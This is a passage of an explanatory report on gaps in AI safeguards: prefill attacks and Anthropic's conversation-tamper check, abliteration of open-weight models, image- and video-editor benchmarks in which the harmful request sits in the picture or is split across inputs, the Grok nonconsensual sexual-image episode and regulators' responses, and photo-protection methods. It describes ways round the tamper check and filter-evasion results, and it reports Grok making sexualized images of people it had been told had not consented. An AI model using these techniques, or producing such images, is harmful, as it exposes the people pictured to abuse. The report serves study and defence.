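Developers mostly used prefilling to control the form of a reply. An opening bracket makes the model write JSON, a standard format for structured data, and the first words of a translation keep it from adding an introduction. In its migration guide, Anthropic recommends using structured outputs or instructions in the system prompt instead.

With structured outputs, the developer specifies a format and the service makes the reply follow it. Anthropic made this feature generally available for its 4.5 models on 29 January 2026, a week before it launched Opus 4.6. Structured outputs are a good replacement for prefilling when a program needs JSON, although a required format can also steer what a model writes. Replacements for other uses are less reliable. For example, a developer can instruct the model to begin directly with a translation, but the model may not comply,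 whereas a prefill fixes the exact opening words.

Many safety evaluations insert text into a model's earlier output to see whether the model will continue bad behavior, as *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes. When a provider stops accepting prefills, outside researchers can no longer run some of these tests on its models without special access.

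### Checking earlier turns

A rule about the last message does not protect the rest of the conversation. The developer's software normally stores the conversation and sends all of it back with each new request, so it can alter the model's earlier messages or invent new ones. Most of the successful attacks in Do's test included an invented earlier turn, which a service that checks only the last message would still accept.

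Between August and November 2026, Anthropic introduced a check that restricts some of this editing, described in its customer article *Preserved thinking*. When Claude reasons before answering, the service returns a record of that reasoning to the developer as an encrypted "thinking block". The developer sends the block back with the next request so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning. The service now verifies that the system prompt, the tools and all the messages before the block have not changed since Claude produced it.

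If anything has changed, the service returns an error. Developers can have the affected blocks removed instead, and Claude then answers without them. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

The stated purpose is to prevent unauthorized *distillation*, which means training one model on another's output. Users who altered the earlier messages could make Claude write out the encrypted reasoning in readable form. Anthropic reports that people have done this on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts, and that models trained on the results can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

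Anthropic does not present the check as a defense against harmful requests, so we can only infer what it does about tampered conversations. It makes one kind of tampering harder, because a user can no longer change the earlier messages and keep the reasoning that followed them. But the check protects the thinking block, so a user who removes the block can still send an edited history. If the history is invented and never contained a thinking block, the service has nothing to compare. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, also explains how to include a turn written by another company's model, so the service does not require Claude to have written every assistant turn. A harmful document also passes the check if it is in the first message and stays unchanged.

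The check also affects legitimate software, because many applications shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools during a conversation. Anthropic offers replacements for some of these edits, including a service that summarizes older turns. For developers who remove a password or an injected instruction from the history, Anthropic advises in its documentation also removing every thinking block after the point where the removed text first appeared, which means Claude has to continue without that reasoning.

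### Prefill results in recent system cards

Anthropic kept testing its models against prefills after it stopped accepting them from developers. Its June 2026 results show that newer models do not necessarily resist prefills better.

Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 was also more likely to continue a prefilled account in which it had already begun harmful actions on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw the same tendency. Anthropic did not consider the tendency entirely new or actively dangerous.

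Claude Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, with extra classifiers for areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Most alignment tests ran on Mythos 5, so the prefill result applies to the underlying model, not to the public product with its classifiers. A limited evaluation found Fable 5 generally less vulnerable to misuse than Anthropic's other recent public models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a similar step backward. Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6 but was more susceptible to prefills and to harmful system prompts, though the rates for both remained low. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model that has improved at refusing harmful requests in general will also resist prefills better.

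In work involving the UK AI Security Institute, Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes notice inserted text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of prefills that contradicted its preferences and never flagged untampered text. A model that notices the insertion may behave better than if it had taken the words as its own, so a prefill test could overstate the model's safety.

### Open-weight models remain exposed

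A service can reject prefills for any model it hosts, including an open-weight one, as Bedrock does with Llama and DeepSeek-R1. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can add the same check to its own server. This stops customers from prefilling, but it doesn't stop a person who downloads the model and runs it privately, because that person controls the server and decides what text the model continues.

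Private users can also modify a model's parameters to remove much of its tendency to refuse, a method called "abliteration". Struppek and colleagues found that models modified this way gave harmful replies to 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. These rates were roughly the same as those for prefilling when all its attempts were counted.

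They also had GPT-5.2 compare the quality of successful replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rated the reply obtained with a prefill higher in 86.9% of pairs, but for the two Qwen3-Next models, it rated the modified version's reply higher in 85.8% and 92.2% of pairs. Someone who wants harmful help from Qwen3-Next may therefore get better results by modifying the model than by prefilling, and training it to resist prefills would not prevent that.

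Making models more resistant to prefilling would still remove an easy method of attack, since prefilling needs very little code and no changes to the model's parameters. Struppek and colleagues say that GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking have stronger internal safeguards than earlier models.

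## Do image editors judge the uploaded picture or only the instruction?

A chat service can still be useful if its provider rejects prefills, but an image editor has to accept seed images, the pictures that users upload as a starting point, because its purpose is to edit them. Its provider therefore has to decide which edits to allow.

### How a seed image enters generation

An editor has to relate the instruction to the picture before it can change anything. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* that two popular open-weight editors, Qwen-Image-Edit and LongCat-Image-Edit, encode the instruction with a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. The encoding of "make the sign larger" therefore depends on the sign in the picture. The part of the editor that draws the new picture works from this encoding and from a detailed copy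 of the original, which it needs to keep the rest of the scene unchanged.

Some companies build image generation into the chat model itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) notes that the model can take pictures as inputs and transform them. In either design, the editor must combine the picture and the words to make the edit, but a separate safety filter may receive much less information.

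A provider can run its checks before generating an image, afterwards or both, but an outside tester usually learns only whether an image came back.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cases where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 refused by returning an error or nothing at all from cases where the model declined in words. Every refusal to produce a picture was an error or an empty response, whereas GPT-5's refusals on tasks that called for text were mostly in words. The protection on pictures therefore seems to have come from filters around the model, not from trained refusal.

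### The same instruction on different pictures

Yang and colleagues built EditSafetyBench, a test of 660 pictures and nine instructions. They took the pictures from UnsafeBench, a collection that sorts safe and unsafe pictures into 11 categories such as violence, hate and political content. From each category they chose 30 safe and 30 unsafe pictures, half of them made by people and half by AI. To avoid borderline cases, they scored the collection with OpenAI's moderation tool, then took the safe pictures with the lowest scores and the unsafe ones with the highest.

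Three of the nine instructions are neutral: improve the quality, adjust the brightness and contrast, and crop the picture. Three would reduce harm, for example by blurring sensitive details. The other three openly ask for something harmful. All nine are general enough to fit any picture, so the wording stays the same when the picture changes.

Yang and colleagues sent all 5,940 combinations to each of four systems. The table shows the share each system blocked, either with a refusal or a persistent error.

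| Picture | Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1 Mini | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Harm-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Harm-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

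Gemini blocked 87.1% of harmful instructions and GPT Image blocked 81.6%, counting safe and unsafe pictures together. When the picture was unsafe and the instruction neutral, Gemini blocked only 24.2% of requests and GPT Image blocked 22.4%.

When the instruction was neutral, replacing a safe picture with an unsafe one raised the blocking rate by about 14 percentage points for Gemini and 16 for GPT Image. Replacing a neutral instruction with a harmful one on a safe picture raised it by about 76 points for Gemini and 75 for GPT Image. Once the instruction was harmful, the picture changed the rate by less than half a point, although both systems still allowed more than a tenth of those requests and could have blocked more.

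Some of these refusals had little to do with the likely result. One harmful instruction was to make unsafe content more prominent, but a safe picture has no such content, so the edit might well do no harm. GPT Image also refused every request that used one harmful instruction but allowed a third of those that used another, although the moderation tool gave both instructions the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words trigger the refusals.

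Yang and colleagues call such systems "vision-blind" in their title, which is a little too strong. They also tried the instructions on 200 ordinary photographs unrelated to the risk categories. Gemini blocked 3.6% of the neutral and harm-reducing edits on these photographs, 10.9% on the safe pictures in the main test and 22.2% on the unsafe ones. For GPT Image, the rates were 0.7%, 7.0% and about 21%. The safe pictures in the main test often touch on a risky theme, and this alone seems to have caused some refusals. The paper gives the rates for safe pictures in the main test as 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for GPT Image, but those figures also include harm-reducing edits of unsafe pictures.

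### Sexual pictures and the other categories

The uploaded picture mattered most for sexual content. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of requests on safe pictures in this category and 24.4% on unsafe ones. GPT Image allowed 60.4% and 14.8%. The category is one of 11 of equal size, but it accounts for roughly half of the overall gap between safe and unsafe pictures for Gemini and more than two-fifths for GPT Image.

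Yang and colleagues attribute this to classifiers for sexual images, which companies have used for over a decade. Hate is harder to recognize because it depends more on context. In the hate category, GPT Image allowed 65.9% of requests to edit safe pictures and 68.1% of requests to edit unsafe ones, so hateful content in the picture made little difference on average.

The editors' decisions also differed from one another and did not match their providers' published rules. In the policies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI prohibits the political content in question and Google does not address it. Yet OpenAI's editor allowed 70.4% of requests to edit unsafe political pictures, while Google's allowed 34.8%.

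### What Qwen's hosted service added

Anyone can download Qwen-Image-Edit, an editor from the Chinese company Alibaba, and run it privately. Alibaba also offers a hosted service based on the same model. The local version blocked nothing in the test, so the hosted version's blocks presumably came from the software around the model.

The hosted service never explicitly refused a request. It returned a persistent error for 11.8% of requests to edit unsafe pictures and 1.7% of requests to edit safe ones. Yang and colleagues interpret this as basic filtering of the text, but their figures suggest that the errors depended mainly on the picture. On unsafe pictures, the error rate was almost the same for neutral, harm-reducing and harmful instructions, between 11.0% and 12.3%.

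It was also mainly sensitive to sexual content. It blocked 61.9% of requests on unsafe sexual pictures, and these blocked requests made up almost half of all those it blocked on unsafe pictures.

### If brightening a violent photograph is harmless

One could argue that a neutral edit, such as brightening a violent photograph, does no new harm. If so, a blocking rate of 24.2% for such edits could even be too high.

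The labels strengthen this objection. Yang and colleagues based their category definitions on OpenAI's 2022 content policy, and the political category covers politicians, ballot boxes and protests. Few people would want an image editor to refuse to crop a picture of a protest. The neutral edits that the systems allowed therefore cannot be counted as failures, and EditSafetyBench does not measure how often the systems cause harm.

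The harm-reducing edits are less open to this objection. Gemini and GPT Image each blocked about a fifth of them on unsafe pictures, nearly as often as they blocked neutral edits. Blurring a violent photograph can hide the violence, while brightening it leaves the violence visible, so a system that judged the likely result would block harm-reducing edits much less often than neutral ones. The same systems accepted most other edits of unsafe pictures. A provider may have reasons to refuse any processing of certain pictures, but that would not explain why these edits were accepted.

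The systems' decisions depended much more on the wording than on the picture, which mattered most when it was sexual. This finding does not depend on anyone's view of brightening. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini both have successors, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

Yang and colleagues scored the editors' decisions, not their outputs, so their results don't show whether accepted edits produce harmful pictures. Lee and colleagues tested this with requests in which the picture and the instruction each look harmless but together call for something harmful. Three AI models graded the results, and their scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample that people also graded, with a correlation of 0.96. The rate of harmful results was 29.0% for GPT-5 and 51.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Google editor that Yang and colleagues also tested.

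When Lee and colleagues requested the same harmful pictures through text alone, again avoiding very explicit wording, the rates were 26.4% and 44.0%. Starting from a seed image made these systems somewhat less safe, but they already missed many harmful requests in text.

### When the picture carries the request

In EditSafetyBench, the user always writes the instruction as text. Hou and colleagues studied cases where the text field is empty and the picture itself shows what the user wants changed. This is a normal way to use recent editors, since pointing to part of a picture is often easier than describing it, but it leaves a text filter with nothing to check.

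Hou and colleagues' test, IESBench, has 1,054 images in 15 risk categories, from invasion of privacy to tampering with evidence. The underlying scenes are harmless, and the harm comes from the requested edit. They count an attack as successful if the system does not reject it. Since the result may still be useless or harmless, they also report how often a request produced a valid edit that scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm. The last column gives the average harm score, with refusals scored as 1.

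| Editor | Not rejected | Valid and highly harmful | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 70.3% | 52.0% | 3.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 80.9% | 70.6% | 3.8 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 94.1% | 83.8% | 4.4 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, hosted | 97.5% | 73.8% | 4.1 |
| BAGEL, open-weight | 100% | 70.6% | 4.1 |
| FLUX.2 [dev], open-weight | 100% | 84.6% | 4.6 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, local | 100% | 90.3% | 4.6 |

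The success rate for GPT Image 1.5 is 70.1% in the abstract but 70.3% in the results. The open-weight models ran without separate filters and rejected nothing, but when Hou and colleagues added a defence to the local Qwen editor, the success rate there fell to 66.9%.

A high success rate alone does not show that the picture helped, because a system might accept the same request in words. Hou and colleagues tested this on about a fifth of the data. GPT Image 1.5 accepted 46.8% of the requests as text and 71.7% as a picture alone. For Nano Banana Pro, Google's editor, the rate rose from 48.8% to 84.4%. The share of highly harmful results also rose, by 12 percentage points for GPT Image 1.5 and 26 for Nano Banana Pro.

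Seedream 4.5, from ByteDance, and the hosted Qwen editor accepted about nine in ten of the text requests, so putting the request in the picture could not raise their acceptance rates much. Their share of highly harmful results fell slightly when the request was in the picture, partly because they sometimes misinterpreted it. An editor that gets better at interpreting pictures can therefore become more dangerous if its safeguards do not also improve.

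The commercial editors were especially likely to accept harmful edits that look ordinary. They accepted at least 97% of requests for false medical images and at least 90% of requests to alter commercial documents such as price tags and contracts. A forged expiry date contains nothing violent or sexual for an image classifier to detect, since the harm lies in what the edit changes and how someone might use it.

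Results for other categories varied by provider. GPT Image 1.5 accepted 95.7% of requests to tamper with copyright marks, compared with 41.3% for Nano Banana Pro. But Nano Banana Pro accepted 84.2% of requests for sexual images, including images of people who had not consented, compared with 38.9% for GPT Image 1.5. Non-consensual sexual images have also caused harm outside the laboratory.

The harm scores came from Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the same family as Nano Banana Pro. On a sample of edited pictures, its scores correlated at 0.79 with those of human judges, and it rated almost the same share of pictures highly harmful as they did. The scores are reliable enough to show that many of the accepted edits were seriously harmful, but small differences between editors' scores mean little.

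### Newer editors have the same gap

In *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (October 2026), Ye, Fan and colleagues compared words and pictures again, with mostly newer editors. They used 766 requests in ten risk categories and kept the original picture and the intended edit the same.

| Editor | Not rejected, request in words | Not rejected, request in picture | Valid and highly harmful, words | Valid and highly harmful, picture |
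|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 18.0% | 59.5% | 16.0% | 55.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 40.4% | 65.9% | 37.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 48.2% | 74.6% | 43.2% | 61.4% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 55.5% | 80.6% | 50.2% | 73.6% |

GPT Image 2 was the most cautious editor both when the request was written and when it was in the picture, but it also had the largest gap between the two. A tester who sent only written requests would have found it more than twice as safe as Nano Banana Pro. Most of that advantage disappeared when the request was in the picture.

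Ye and colleagues then split each request between the text and the pictures so that neither contained all of it. GPT Image 2 accepted 68.3% of these requests, and 62.1% led to valid and highly harmful edits. The editor had to work out the complete request to carry it out, but the safeguards either did not put it together or did not recognize it as harmful.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), version 2.0's core safeguards have the same foundations as those for version 1.5. This may help explain why the two versions share a weakness, although their rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different requests. OpenAI has since released versions 2.5 and 2.6, which none of the tests here included. For 2.5, it describes analyzing the text and picture together, which is the kind of check needed for these requests.

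### Seed images for video

A video generator usually treats the seed image as the first frame and creates the frames that follow. Some also accept a last frame and generate the frames in between. A harmless picture may become the start of a harmful scene, so a check on the seed image has to predict events that the image does not show.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-Bench*, describe a picture of two presidential candidates paired with an instruction to make them hug. The picture and the instruction are both harmless, but the result is a realistic video of something that never happened. Their benchmark pairs 392 starting frames with text prompts in ten categories.

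In one test, the filter Llama Guard received only the prompt, and the filter LLaVA-Guard received only the picture. In seven categories, these filters failed about 80% of the time. They did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the prompt often stated the harmful action. Even so, Llama Guard caught only 35% of the self-harm prompts, and it caught none of the misinformation prompts.

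Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the videos for harm, with higher scores meaning more harm. The average scores of five generators ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for the open-weight model CogVideoX. These models are now old. Gen-3 Turbo's low score is also partly due to poor performance, since it had the lowest video quality score and struggled even with a harmless request for a person dancing.

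In *VPA-Guard*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent video generators with 452 requests in which the picture conveyed the harmful instruction and the text was vague. The requests succeeded 74.8% of the time on Google's Veo 3.1, 81.2% on Hailuo, 99.6% on Kling 2.6 and 100% on Wan 2.7. In 85 of them, the user supplied two frames and the harmful event was to happen between them. These succeeded 72.9% of the time on Veo, close to its overall rate.

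A vision-language model rated the severity of the videos and put the four generators in the same order. Its ratings correlated only moderately with those of three human experts (about 0.55), though the agreement was closer for pictures and prompts. Sun and colleagues suggest that harm in a video is harder to rate because it can emerge gradually. The video severity scores are therefore less reliable than those for edited pictures, but the success rates leave little doubt that Kling and Wan accepted almost everything.

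## What harm have edits of uploaded photographs done, and what changed?

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok turn photographs of women and children into sexualized pictures, which Grok posted publicly. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, owns both Grok and X.

### What users could do with other people's photographs

X users could reply to someone else's post, ask Grok's public account to change the photograph in it, and get the result as another public post. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), describes requests to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. Some of the women were influencers, musicians or actresses, but others appeared to be ordinary users. One woman demanded that Grok immediately delete a picture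 of her because she had never given it permission.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days through 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Tools for making fake nudes existed before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, told the New York Times that no earlier tool had Grok's distribution, ease of use or place inside a large platform.

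### How large the estimates are, and what they count

Researchers measured the share of sexualized images in different ways.

| Count | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million |
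| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, published 5 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, reports in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. That is about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%.

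CCDH extrapolated from its sample to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 images in the sample as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That number is large enough to make sampling error negligible. The estimate for children, more than 23,000 images, rests on only 101 images in the sample. Even if CCDH classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also counted revealing clothing such as swimwear as sexualized, so its figure for children is not a count of illegal images.

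These totals don't show how many images began as a photograph of a real person, or how many of those people objected. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves or asked for invented people. The most direct evidence comes from a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin who analyzed about 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported. The sample is too small to scale up to 4.4 million images, but it suggests that edits of real people were common.

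### Consent is the missing fact

A request to change someone's clothes into swimwear is mildly worded. People might make it for a holiday photograph of themselves, or a clothing shop for a picture of a model it has hired. The same request produces an abusive image when the photograph is of a stranger. A filter that checks only the instruction has to treat all these requests alike, as it does with "finish this file".

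Giving a filter the uploaded photograph helps less than giving it the code of half-written ransomware, because the code contains evidence of its purpose, while a photograph of a woman in a winter coat is innocent. A picture of a woman in a bikini may also be innocent on its own. The harm is that the edited picture realistically shows the woman in the original photograph in a way she did not agree to. A check that compares the two pictures could detect that an edit has undressed a recognizable person, but not whether she had agreed.

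Two requests can have the same instruction, photograph and result and differ only in whether the person pictured consented. The provider therefore has to choose a default for such edits or look for evidence of consent elsewhere. If it refuses to undress anyone who looks real, it also refuses adults editing pictures of themselves.

X had some of that outside evidence. The Guardian reported that users were making these requests in replies to self-portraits that women had posted. In such cases, X could tell that the account asking for the edit was not the one that had posted the photograph. That is better evidence of whether the woman consented than the wording of the request, though it does not settle the question.

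### What xAI restricted

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. The number of images fell considerably, but the tool would still make the same edits for those users.

The second restriction came on 14 January and applied to all users, including paying ones. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that X had announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". This was a default of the kind described above, because it applied whether or not the person pictured had agreed.

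The restriction was incomplete. By 22 January, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). In the first round, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures. In a second round five days later, it produced sexualized images for 29 of 43 prompts, even when the reporters said the person had not consented.

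In these cases the reporters had told Grok that the person in the photograph had not consented, so a lack of information cannot explain why it went ahead. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. Those refusals are only partly reassuring, because a filter on instructions can catch an open statement that someone has not consented. Most people who want such a picture have no reason to mention consent, and the test does not show how the other systems treat requests that leave it out.

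In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points to a lack of investment in safety. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle concludes that xAI had either removed Grok's safeguards or never built them.

### What regulators have done

Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on the second weekend of January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Britain's data protection office began investigating X and xAI on 3 February.

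Ofcom has still not decided whether X breached its duties. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside the duties that specifically protect children. It had found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, but X had fixed that fault, which was unrelated to the reports about Grok. Ofcom plans another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

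In Britain, Ofcom could investigate X because users shared the images there. But it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act does not generally cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user in private, apart from a rule on age checks for pornography. X's January restrictions had not extended to the standalone service either.

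The Commission's case under the Digital Services Act was also undecided on 3 December 2026. The Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their own services. X had filed three annual risk reports, and according to Vergnolle none mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Canada's privacy watchdog concluded in June 2026 that Grok's image tool had violated Canadian privacy law, according to a Reuters report cited in *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people can protect their photographs from AI editing.

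### The line at exposed skin is a choice

X's restriction of 14 January concerned revealing clothing, but some people object just as strongly to edits that leave a person fully dressed by most standards.

SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) recounts a test that the Guardian published on 1 October 2026. The reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave four AI assistants a picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok made the edit, and ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Gemini first replied that it could not remove clothing or head coverings without the person's consent, but it complied when the request was reworded. Claude cannot edit images and replied that it would not have made this edit anyway.

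When Bhuiyan asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, both declined. ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a dress would expose the body, while removing a hijab only changes a head covering. Later in the exchange, it acknowledged that uncovering the hair of a woman who wears a hijab can violate her privacy or religious practice.

The test harmed nobody, because the woman in the picture was AI-generated, and it included too few requests to give a failure rate. It does show that the systems had a rule about undressing people that did not apply to hair. Gemini's first refusal shows that a provider can set a different limit, although Gemini did not keep to it.

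Drawing the line at exposed skin is practical. Image classifiers have long been able to detect nudity, and laws against intimate images already define roughly what they forbid. A rule against removing anything from anyone's head would also block many harmless edits of hats and helmets. But a rule based on skin can miss edits that the person in the photograph would object to. A picture showing the hair of a woman who covers it in public may expose her in a way that a picture of bare arms would not expose someone else.

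Such edits were already part of the Grok case. WIRED reviewed 500 of Grok's images from 6 to 9 January and found that in about 5%, users had made Grok remove a woman's religious or cultural clothing or add such clothing to her. One edit, of three Muslim women, drew more than 700,000 views.

In September 2026 a French politician, Julien Odoul of the National Rally, posted an AI-altered photograph of a woman crossing a street. The edit replaced her headscarf and long dress with uncovered hair, a sleeveless top and trousers. She was not a public figure. Sabrina Sebaihi, a Green deputy, filed a complaint with the Paris prosecutor. It cited provocation to discrimination and the unauthorized algorithmic alteration of a real person's image, and the second ground applies regardless of how much skin the altered image shows.

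### Rules on supplying, making and sharing

Action against one company leaves many other tools available. In July 2026, AI Forensics tested the nine most-used image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and run them in a browser. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that seven of them produced a fake nude from a basic request. The sample was small, but it covered the tools people used most. France's high commissioner for childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, to the country's media regulator and to Pharos, the police service for reports of illegal online content.

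An EU ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

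A company that supplies a system breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without major technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards against this. A general photo editor can therefore fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to undress people. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Businesses and others that use a system in their work break the ban only if they use it to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

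Under one exception, an edit to a picture of an adult does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the intimate parts than the original nor changes the nature of a sexual act already shown. The ban would therefore cover editing a photograph to undress a clothed person, but not brightening an existing nude photograph.

The ban refers to "intimate parts" and does not mention hair. Whether it covers pictures of people in bikinis will depend on how regulators and courts interpret that term. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

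British law also applies to the person who asks for the picture. Sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to share one, was already an offense, including when AI made the image. Creating such an image or requesting its creation has also been an offense since 6 February 2026. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made ones. It does not punish someone who makes such an image and keeps it private.

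Platforms in both countries must now remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline, according to *Targeted and Ignored* by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026). They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked about one in six of the women to deepfake pornography. That figure includes pages that only advertised a tool beside a politician's portrait and search results whose content was no longer available. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were still online. Much of the material is on small sites outside the EU, which regulators find difficult to reach, and removal depends on victims finding and reporting the images.

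### Protecting a photograph before upload

The owner of a photograph can also try to make it unusable for editing. MIRAGE changes a picture so slightly that people barely notice, but a commercial editor's safety filter mistakes it for prohibited content, and the editor refuses to work on it, whatever the instruction. The change works like a refusal by the owner, although the filter still has no information about consent.

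In June 2026, Nasery and colleagues tested 148 images protected so that AI editors would refuse to alter them. When asked for ordinary, harmless edits, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 refused for all of the images, xAI's Grok Imagine for 94.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image for 88.5%. Earlier protection methods, which try to spoil the edited picture instead of triggering a refusal, worked on at most 14.2% of images with any of these editors.

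Photographs are often altered online, so Nasery and colleagues also tested altered versions of 48 protected pictures of people. The editors still refused to edit any of them after compression, resizing or a simulated screenshot. They refused 73% to 77% of the pictures after the kind of cropping and sharpening that social networks apply to previews.

The protection is much weaker against a technically skilled person who tries to remove it. The most effective such attack on the commercial editors reduced refusals to between 6% and 11%. Some of the resulting pictures no longer looked like the person. When Nasery and colleagues counted those as protected too, the protection rate was 48% for GPT-Image but at most 15% for the other two editors. MIRAGE also relies on the editor having a filter, so by itself it does little against an open-weight editor on a private computer.

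The best results came from the strongest setting in the main tests, and stronger changes to a picture can leave visible traces. At half that strength, the editors refused roughly 69% to 90% of the pictures of people. Protecting one picture takes about 15 minutes on a specialized processor, and the editors will then also refuse the owner's harmless edits.

Nasery and colleagues expect providers to keep their filters cautious, because a harmful picture damages a company more than an unnecessary refusal does. But the protection exploits a mistake in the filter, so a provider that corrects the mistake will also remove the protection, perhaps without knowing that anyone relied on it. Results for Grok changed considerably between early and mid-June, and Nasery and colleagues think unannounced updates may be the reason. Protecting a photograph before upload also cannot help with copies already online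 or with photographs that other people take and post.

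## Why will a model finish code that it would refuse to write?

Models often complete programs that they would refuse to write from a description, even when the unfinished code contains clear evidence of a harmful purpose. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Code completion and fill-in-the-middle

In *code completion*, a programmer supplies part of a program and the model writes more of it. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In function-level completion, the model writes a function's body from little more than its name. In block-level completion, it fills a gap in code that someone has already begun.

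The second form is an example of *fill-in-the-middle*, which means generating a missing part from the text on both sides of it. A language model normally predicts each token only from what comes before, so developers rearrange the training examples. They cut a passage m out of an ordinary file and put it at the end, after the text that preceded the gap, p, and the text that followed it, s. Training then raises

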